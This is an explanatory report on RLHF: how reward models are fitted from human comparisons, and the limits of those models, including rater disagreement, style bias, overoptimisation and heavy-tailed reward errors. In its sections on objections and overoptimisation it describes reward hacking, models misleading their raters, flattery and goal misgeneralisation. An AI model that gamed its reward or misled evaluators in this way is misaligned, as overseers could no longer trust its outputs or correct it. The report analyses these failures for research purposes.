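# Is RLHF a Realistic Route to Artificial General Intelligence? Reward Models and Their Alternatives

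## What RLHF is, and the claim that it leads to AGI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its work. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success but most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind used it in 2017 to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to turn a text-predicting model into the assistant ChatGPT. Much of the interest in RLHF comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current alignment work, used at all the leading labs. Lambert (2026), in the *RLHF Book*, describes it more modestly as one part of "post-training", the work developers do on a language model after its long initial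 training on text.

Whether the same method could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or keep an AGI aligned, depends first on what the training does.

### The three stages, followed through one request

Training begins with a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text. Lambert compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated web-page text about gambling rules and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models supplied the fact, but post-training had taught Tülu 3 to give it as an answer.

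Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the method that became standard. They applied it to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, and named the result InstructGPT. Their paper includes a sample request in the style of those customers sent: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A base model might well follow this with similar requests, because such lines often appear in lists on the web.

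In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a human labeller writes a good reply to the career request, and developers train the model to predict that reply, much as it earlier learned to predict web pages. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rate replies, and the training set for this stage contained about 13,000 requests.

Comparing replies is usually easier than writing them, so in the second stage the model produces several replies to the career request and the labeller ranks them. One might suggest asking for a different project or taking an evening class, while another offers five ways of saying "stay positive". Developers use rankings on about 33,000 requests to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a single number. The number is higher for the kinds of replies that labellers preferred.

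The third stage is reinforcement learning. A system acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. The model under training is the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes a new reply to the career request, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) nudges the probabilities up or down. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far. In the form that Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, give, the total reward is

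r(x, y) − η · KL(π, π₀)

where x is the request, y the reply, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that starting model, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and η sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps replies close to the kind on which developers trained the reward model, where its scores deserve most trust.

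The 31,000 requests used in this last stage have no human labels, so people's preferences reach the policy only through the reward model. Developers can then repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and training a new reward model on them. The preferences come from a small number of people. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

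### What counts as AGI

In this report, AGI means a system that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. The case for RLHF as a route to AGI looks stronger under some definitions than others.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that 吴 (2026) compares with its rivals in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. By that definition, any training that turns a raw text predictor into something businesses can use looks like progress. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead define it as having the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people and give a score from 0% to 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that systems from 2024 and 2025 have "jagged" results under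 this approach, with high scores for knowledge but critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. It is hard to see how RLHF, which rewards preferred replies, would fix that memory deficit.

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also reports Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a system works out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The model was the same in both cases, so the software around a model can evidently add a good deal of measured generality that did not come from training with rewards.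 This makes it harder to credit a high score to any training method.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that RLHF leads to AGI may mean that RLHF produces general ability (the ability claim) or that it can align a generally able system, wherever the ability came from (the alignment claim). A third claim, the bottleneck claim, is that the reward model is what limits alignment, so a better reward would give a better-aligned system.

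If a model learned everything it knows and can do from predicting text, and RLHF only taught it to use this on request, the ability claim would be false, but the alignment claim could still be true. If human ratings instead made a system much better at planning and persuasion but also taught it to tell its raters what they like to hear, RLHF would have produced ability and failed at alignment.

The bottleneck claim can likewise be true when the alignment claim is false. On work too difficult for people to judge, RLHF might fail only because the scores are wrong, and the same training would succeed with correct scores. Several proposed replacements for the learned reward rely on this hope, including verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a test suite. Conversely, RLHF might align a system well enough for ordinary purposes, with adequate reward models, while the remaining failures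 come from attackers who craft inputs to trick the finished model.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A rise in exam scores after RLHF is relevant to the ability claim. A more obliging chatbot is evidence for the alignment claim, but only on tasks where the raters could recognise good work. Neither result shows that the reward model is the bottleneck. Evidence for that would be an improvement in alignment when developers change only the reward.

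### Where the claims came from

RLHF's first well-known success had the modest aim of making human oversight practical. Earlier researchers had trained simple agents on human ratings, but modern reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to rate in full. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and trained a reward model to predict their judgments the rest of the time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward by hand. The paper's long-term goal is for powerful systems to serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity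 goals", and it makes no claim about AGI.

A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) set out a research programme based on the technique. It split the problem of building aligned agents into learning *what* the user wants, with a reward model, and learning *how* to achieve it, with reinforcement learning. This approach assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. For work that people cannot evaluate unaided, the paper suggested recursive reward modelling, in which agents already trained this way help evaluate the next one.

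Their central claim is a large one. "The ambition of reward modeling is to solve *all* design specification problems", they write, meaning every case in which an agent's incentives differ from what the user intended, such as an incentive to resist being switched off or to cheat when unsupervised. They call the approach "a one-stop solution for this entire class of safety problems". In its support they offer a short existence proof:

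1. Let H be the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as intended.
2. If H is not empty, define a reward that pays the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H.
3. Any policy that is optimal for this reward produces behaviour from H with probability 1.

So a suitable reward exists whenever aligned behaviour is possible. The proof is sound but has little practical use, since writing down H would already require knowing which behaviour is aligned. Leike and colleagues note that it leaves open whether a reward model can represent such a reward, learn it from a practical amount of data and generalise correctly, and whether the trained agent then comes close enough to H. They describe the programme as a set of research questions and warn against treating it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

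Their paper comes closest to the ability claim when they describe reinforcement learning as a framework general enough to express "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer". That is close to the standard in OpenAI's charter. But a framework that can express a task does not by itself supply the ability to do it, and in their proposal that ability comes from the agent. One advantage they list for reward modelling is that developers can plug in a more capable agent when one becomes available. They propose a conditional version of the alignment claim, and they do not fully endorse the bottleneck claim either, because they describe a "reward-result gap", in which an agent with a correct reward still fails to behave accordingly, for instance because it explored too little in training.

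By 2022 OpenAI had applied the method to language models that customers used every day. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published that August with Leike as its first author, sets out three lines of work: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate AI, and training AI to do alignment research. OpenAI thought it could probably build systems aligned enough to advance alignment research substantially, even without fundamentally new ideas. But it also wrote, "We don't expect RL from human feedback to be sufficient to align AGI", because RLHF assumes people can accurately evaluate what the system does. The plan uses RLHF as "a core building block" for methods that might scale further.

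In the same document, OpenAI grants that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with engineering a good training signal, but adds that such a signal will still be necessary. OpenAI leaves open whether the training signal is the bottleneck.

Stronger language appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, saying it had trained the model by the same methods as InstructGPT. Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and the technology company ByteDance, open their paper by calling language models a blueprint for the advance of AGI, and describe RLHF as "the pivotal technological paradigm underpinning this pursuit". The pursuit is alignment with humans, so this too is an alignment claim, though it is easy to misread because AGI is named only two sentences earlier. They also make one of the firmest statements of the bottleneck claim, that the reward model's quality "directly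 determines the upper bound of the policy model". Their experiments used chat assistants of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are far from general intelligence. None of these works claims that RLHF alone would make a system generally intelligent.

### Where the objections fall

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists 23 problems with RLHF. It groups them by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy, with two more that arise from training the reward model and policy together. It calls a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. It classifies ten of the problems as fundamental, though it acknowledges that the distinction is not sharp.

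| Where the problem arises | Problems that Casper and colleagues call fundamental | Examples they call tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People judge difficult work badly; models can mislead them; better feedback costs more; richer forms of feedback are less efficient | Careless mistakes; unrepresentative or biased raters |
| Reward model | A reward function may not capture one person's values; a single function cannot represent a diverse society; the model can learn the wrong pattern from correct labels; training hard against an imperfect score leads to reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) | The difficulty and cost of evaluating reward models |
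| Policy | It can behave badly in new situations even if every training reward was correct; optimal agents tend to seek power | Unstable training; attacks with hostile inputs; loss of variety in answers |

The career request shows how the three places differ. The labeller who preferred one list of ideas could not know whether its advice would help anyone six months later. The reward model, fitted to many such choices, may give higher scores to longer or warmer lists because labellers tended to prefer them. After thousands of scored replies, the policy may have acquired a general tendency to encourage people, which works well enough for this request but badly when someone describes a foolish plan.

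Eight of the ten fundamental problems lie in the feedback or the reward model. This gives the bottleneck claim some support, provided the claim covers the human judgements behind the reward as well as the network fitted to them. But the number of problems is a poor guide to their severity, and the other two are of a different kind. Reward specification is the problem of making the reward score what people want. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training rewards but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite a scenario in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the mechanism that gives out rewards instead of the rewarded task. Both goals could earn exactly the same scores during training, so a more accurate reward model would not necessarily distinguish between them.

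## How human comparisons become a reward model

The labeller who ranks replies to the career request records only which reply is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. Most developers get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. It assumes that every reply has a hidden strength, and that a reply's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. In the form that Lambert gives in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book, the strength is the exponential of a score r, so that

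P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that 73% of judgements should favour A, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

### Fitting the scores

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a reply into a single score. They then break the rankings into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine replies to each request, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. For each pair the network scores both replies, and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

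loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Some papers write it as log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which is the same quantity.

| Score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Minimising the average loss means finding the scores that make the labellers' choices most probable. Each pair pushes on the scores in proportion to the probability that the network gave to the rejected reply. That probability is 0.12 if the network scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, and 0.88 if it scores it 2 points below. Training therefore concentrates on the network's mistakes, but also on the labellers' mistakes, because a wrong label on an obvious pair pushes harder than a correct one.

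When every labeller prefers A, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two responses' scores becomes. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting (learning accidents of the sample). However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models in many configurations for *RewardBench 2*, and eight of the eighteen best were trained with two passes.

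The comparisons determine only the differences between scores for replies to the same request, because those are the replies labellers compare. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to the career request changes no prediction, even if the scores for other requests stay the same. A list of career ideas and a piece of code that both score 3 are therefore not necessarily equally good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the replies their labellers had written averaged zero. These arbitrary shifts do little harm in reinforcement learning, which depends on how replies to the same request compare. They are more of a problem for a developer who wants to withhold every answer below a certain score, because the comparisons don't determine where that threshold should be.

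### What a single score leaves out

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. With a score gap of d, the average loss is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), which is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6. The fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour, regardless of how strongly raters feel. If A is worth 1 unit more than B to each person in the majority and 5 units less to each person in the minority, choosing A over B leaves people worse off by an average of 1.4 units, yet the reward model still steers the policy towards A. The fitted gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked A six times in ten, so the score cannot distinguish widespread indifference from strong disagreement.

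Adding a third reply to the comparisons can reverse the order in which a reward model ranks the first two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, Bradley-Terry training on their choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and raters see each pair equally often. A majority prefers A to B, but B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%, so the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. Choosing B is defensible, since nobody ranks it last, but it is harder to defend letting the order of A and B depend on whether C was in the dataset.

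Raters may also want several things at once. *The Reward Model is the Bottleneck* (2026), a practitioner's essay based on experience and without data, describes raters who prefer one reply for its accuracy and another for its safety. It argues that over many such conflicts, the reward model's score becomes an average that serves neither aim well.

### How often raters disagree

Raters often disagree. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% on a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They analysed two datasets in which several people judged each item. In MultiPref, raters took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, where raters mark single replies from 0 to 4, helpfulness marks spanned at least two points in 43% of cases, and 24% of replies received both low and high marks. Agreement also depends on the topic. In MultiPref, raters agreed completely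 on harmlessness in 87% of cases.

The labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study, whom OpenAI had screened and instructed, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained the reward model on comparisons from four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 70% of those made by the held-out group. So its predictions generalised to new labellers, at least among people whom the same company had screened and instructed.

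If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting a rater's choice is somewhere between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is distributed. If the same share p of raters sides with the majority on every pair, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That equals 0.73 when p is 0.84, so a perfect model would be right 84% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would be right only 73% of the time. The InstructGPT reward model may therefore have been close to the highest possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

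A reward model can keep some of the disagreement among human raters if it predicts a range of scores. Wang and colleagues replaced the usual scoring layer with a small diffusion network, which starts from random noise and refines it into a possible score. They drew 32 samples per reply. The samples formed separate clusters for 63% of replies that had received both low and high human marks for helpfulness, and for 38% of replies with similar marks. When the model could abstain on the least certain 30% of decisions, its accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

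They also tested the bottleneck claim more directly by training the same starting policy against different reward models. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, the policy began at 59.4. It reached 71.5 and 73.6 with two conventional reward models and 74.8 with theirs. Changing only the reward model helped a little, but better chat is weak evidence of better alignment. Standard RLHF also still requires one number per reply, so the researchers average the samples, which discards the disagreement that the network had captured.

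### Length and polish

Disagreement between raters shows up in the data, but a bias they share, such as a weakness for long or well-formatted replies, looks just like a preference for quality, and the reward model learns it in the same way. *The Reward Model is the Bottleneck* lists features that its author has seen reward models overvalue: length, numbered lists, the word "certainly" and opening with a restatement of the question. None of these is bad in itself, but they tend to accompany good replies in the training data, and nothing in training teaches the network to distinguish them from quality.

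RM-Bench, a test for reward models, includes pairs in which the worse answer looks more polished. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a reward model therefore scores well only if it favors substance over style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives results by difficulty. One reward model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly on 88.9% of the easy pairs but only 42.1% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. The other published reward models in that group scored between 45% and 63% on the hard pairs. The best of a later series, Skywork-Reward-V2, reached 93.5% with 8 billion parameters after training on a collection of 40 million preference pairs. A model of the same design trained on the series' original preference data had reached 86.5%. Better data can therefore remove much of the style bias, which is not an inevitable result of learning from comparisons.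 But RM-Bench covers only the biases its designers thought to test.

### How accurate reward models have become

RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, measures how well they choose between a good and a bad reply. Leading scores are now close to the maximum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 93.1% and its own model at 93.6%.

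Malik and colleagues built a harder successor, RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 requests, most of them written by real users and not previously released, and usually presents one correct reply with three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The questions cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth category, ties, includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The Skywork model that scored 93.1% on the original RewardBench scored 73.1% on RewardBench 2.

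The highest score that Malik and colleagues list is 84.1%, for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. It scored 98% on staying on topic and 97% on safety, but only 66% on following precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 85.0%, and 86.0% with extra material for individual questions. Its system is a language model that reasons in text and consults checklists and tools before it decides. The best conventional reward model in that paper's comparison was still the Skywork model, at 84.1%.

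These figures are not comparable to the 72% for InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicts raters' choices, whereas RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether it picks the answer that the benchmark's designers established as correct. A reward model that perfectly reproduced its raters' preferences, including their errors, could do badly on RewardBench 2.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach poorly

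A reward model is useful only if it improves a policy, and its accuracy predicts this better in some settings than in others. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several replies (here 16) and the reward model picks one. RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the quality of the chosen replies (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

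These results count against Zheng and colleagues' statement that the reward model's quality sets the upper bound for the policy, if quality means benchmark accuracy. They are weaker evidence on the bottleneck claim itself, because the PPO experiment tested policies mainly on knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model's origin mattered more than its score. Policies performed much worse when the reward model was built from a different line of models than the policy, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models.

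In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but learning also depends on the gaps between them. Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely the further its score is above the average for the policy's own replies. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the career request, and one reward model ranks them perfectly, scoring them as 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. The best reply is only 0.015 above average, so each update hardly changes the policy. A second reward model scores the same replies as 0, 2, 1 and 3, which puts the middle two in the wrong order. But its best reply is 1.5 above average, a hundred times as far, so the policy moves towards it quickly.

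Razin and colleagues prove the general version: if a reward model gives a policy's replies nearly equal scores, training is extremely slow, no matter how accurately it ranks them. Their experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, support this. They also show that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's replies and nearly equal scores to another's, so no benchmark that tests the reward model alone can fully predict how well it will train a given policy. This is consistent with the effect of origin that Malik and colleagues observed.

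The theorem is about the speed of learning. With unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the perfectly ordered scores would eventually produce the better policy. A developer could also repair the toy example by multiplying every score by 100, but with a real reward model this would magnify the errors in the scores, which may be larger than the true differences between similar replies. Large gaps between scores can also lead to overoptimisation sooner, because the policy learns faster from a flawed score.

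### Human feedback as a narrow channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) traces the limit to the people who give the feedback. It treats a rater as a communication channel with two steps. In a context that everyone can see, such as the request, the rater forms a judgement based on what they want, then expresses that judgement as feedback. Neither step can add information about what the rater wants, so the feedback carries at most as much of that information as the step with the smaller capacity allows.

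Now suppose that U is one of M equally likely targets, each calling for a different action. A right action costs at most ε and a wrong one at least ε + Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fano's inequality, a standard result on guessing from limited information, then gives

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With 1,024 possible targets, log M is 10 bits. A single comparison between two replies carries at most 1 bit, so if every wrong action costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, the average loss is at least 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The number of labels appears nowhere in the formula. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot bring the loss below this floor, and that once the feedback has yielded its useful information, further training fits the raters' quirks. On this account, flattery and reward hacking are partly a kind of overfitting to people.

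The argument is purely theoretical, and the floor depends on assumptions that ordinary RLHF mostly breaks. The most important is that each piece of feedback concerns a new target, drawn independently of the others. If people's wishes are stable, many comparisons concern the same target, and their information accumulates. A rater who picks the better reply 73% of the time supplies at most 0.16 bits per comparison. Even so, with 1,024 possible targets the floor reaches zero after fewer than 60 comparisons, and InstructGPT's developers had rankings for 33,000 requests. The proof also assumes that the target is independent of the context, so that a request reveals nothing about what the person wants, although someone who asks for five ideas about a career has already revealed most of it.

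Cao's model also assumes that the channel has no memory, so one judgement does not affect the next, but real raters get used to the task and their judgements drift. The floor also depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. In Cao's version for rankings, the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, and two rankings of nine replies can differ in only one pair out of 36. The guaranteed loss is then below 0.03 even if the feedback carries no information. Cao names measuring C as a priority for future work.

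Besides the floor, Cao gives an upper bound on the loss that depends on the same capacity, C. As labels accumulate, the capacity-based form of this bound approaches the training loss plus √((C + I)/2), where I is the information that the context gives about the target. When C + I is 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) or more, the bound is at least 1, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

The argument is stronger when people's wishes vary and each person gives little feedback, as when a single assistant serves millions of users. It also holds, without most of the mathematics, when all labellers have the same blind spot. If none of them can see a subtle error in a reply, even a million comparisons carry no information about that error, and training a larger reward model on the same comparisons would not help.

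## What happens when a model is trained against the learned reward

In the last stage of RLHF, the policy learns from the reward model's scores, including the wrong ones. The harm from a wrong score depends on how strongly training favours high scores and how often the starting model already gave the overrated reply. The training objective shows how these two factors combine.

### The objective and its optimum

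For each request x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

This is the average of the penalised reward that Zheng and colleagues give, with β in place of their η as the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. For example, a policy that keeps only a set of replies that together make up one in a thousand of the starting model's replies, in their original proportions, has moved log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

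The objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Take one request, differentiate with respect to the probability of one reply, and add a constant c to keep the probabilities summing to 1. At the optimum,

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + c = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

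where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the ideal result of training is the starting model with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. A reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

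Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible reply. PPO and similar algorithms approach it in small steps and may stop well short, but the formula still shows what training moves the model toward.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a question has three possible answers and β is 0.1. The reward model gives 0 to an ordinary, unhelpful answer and 1 to both a correct answer and a flawed one that looks right.

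| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Multiplier, exp(r/β) | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Correct | 0.1% | 1 | 22,026 | 9% |
| Flawed but overrated | 1% | 1 | 22,026 | 90.5% |

Training raises the average reward from 0.011 to 0.996 and makes the correct answer 90 times as likely, but the policy now gives the flawed answer nine times in ten. The flawed answer started out ten times as common as the correct one, and it stays that way because training multiplies both probabilities by the same number. Optimising harder cannot change that ratio, so the correct answer can never exceed one response in eleven. A stronger penalty only limits how much both probabilities rise. With β at 0.2, the correct answer reaches 6% and the flawed one 57%.

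Correcting the reward model so that the flawed answer scores 0, with nothing else changed, raises the correct answer's final probability to 96%. Even a partial correction helps a good deal, since lowering the flawed answer's score to 0.8 brings the correct one to 42%. In this example the reward is the limit, which is consistent with the bottleneck claim. However, the starting model determines how much harm the error does. If the correct answer had begun at 1% and the flawed one at 0.1%, the same faulty reward would have produced a policy that was right 90.5% of the time.

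The flawed answer in the table has the same reward as the correct one. The problem is worse when the flawed answer has a higher reward. Suppose the model initially gives the correct answer 1% of the time, with a reward of 1, and a flawed answer only 0.01% of the time, with a reward of 1.5.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward | Correct | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% |
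| 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.66 | 56% | 7% |
| 0.15 | 4.3 | 1.01 | 71% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.30 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 9.2 | 1.50 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The average reward rises all the way down the table, but the share of correct answers peaks at about 71% and then falls sharply. The stage after the peak, when the reward still rises but true quality falls, is called overoptimisation. A developer who could see only the reward would have no reason to stop training when quality peaked.

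### The laws of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but later researchers still use this set-up. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human labels, so Gao and his colleagues replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose "gold" scores they defined as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and used the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

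They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n selection. Best-of-n involves no training, but picking the proxy's favourite of n replies does shift the distribution, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and between reward models. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is the rate at which exploiting the proxy reduces it. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic, best-of-n behaves as follows.

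| Replies to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 0 |

Selecting the reply that the proxy scores highest out of 16 is enough for 90% of the possible gain, but selecting it out of 24 million is no better than picking a reply at random. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that its prediction held.

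Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse, so the same KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods. They looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. b fell smoothly as reward models got larger. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

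*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods which train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise, and that the scaling law for reinforcement learning fits them too.

### Why true quality turns down

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Random error in the scores is the simplest cause, but it explains only part of the pattern. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, and the rest is luck. This kind of noise makes gains smaller than they appear, but it doesn't cause a decline, because true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to the policy producing replies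 unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but the policy then writes answers so long that the pattern no longer holds.

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this by keeping the policy close to the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare. Suppose the chance that a reply's score exceeds t is 1/t³, and that all the highest scores are errors. Scores above 1,000 then occur one time in a billion. A policy that gives such replies one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 1 point of average reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats from the starting model. If it instead gives replies scoring above a million one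 time in a million, it gains at least as much with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. A policy can therefore earn arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence, without being any more useful than the starting model. This does not work with light tails. If the chance of exceeding t were exp(−t), using the 1,000-point threshold would require a divergence of about 1 nat for the same gain, and higher thresholds would not reduce it.

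Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes the policy's true quality grow without bound. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores on the larger model. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would move about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. This makes the catastrophic case look unlikely for those models, though the search could not cover every possible input.

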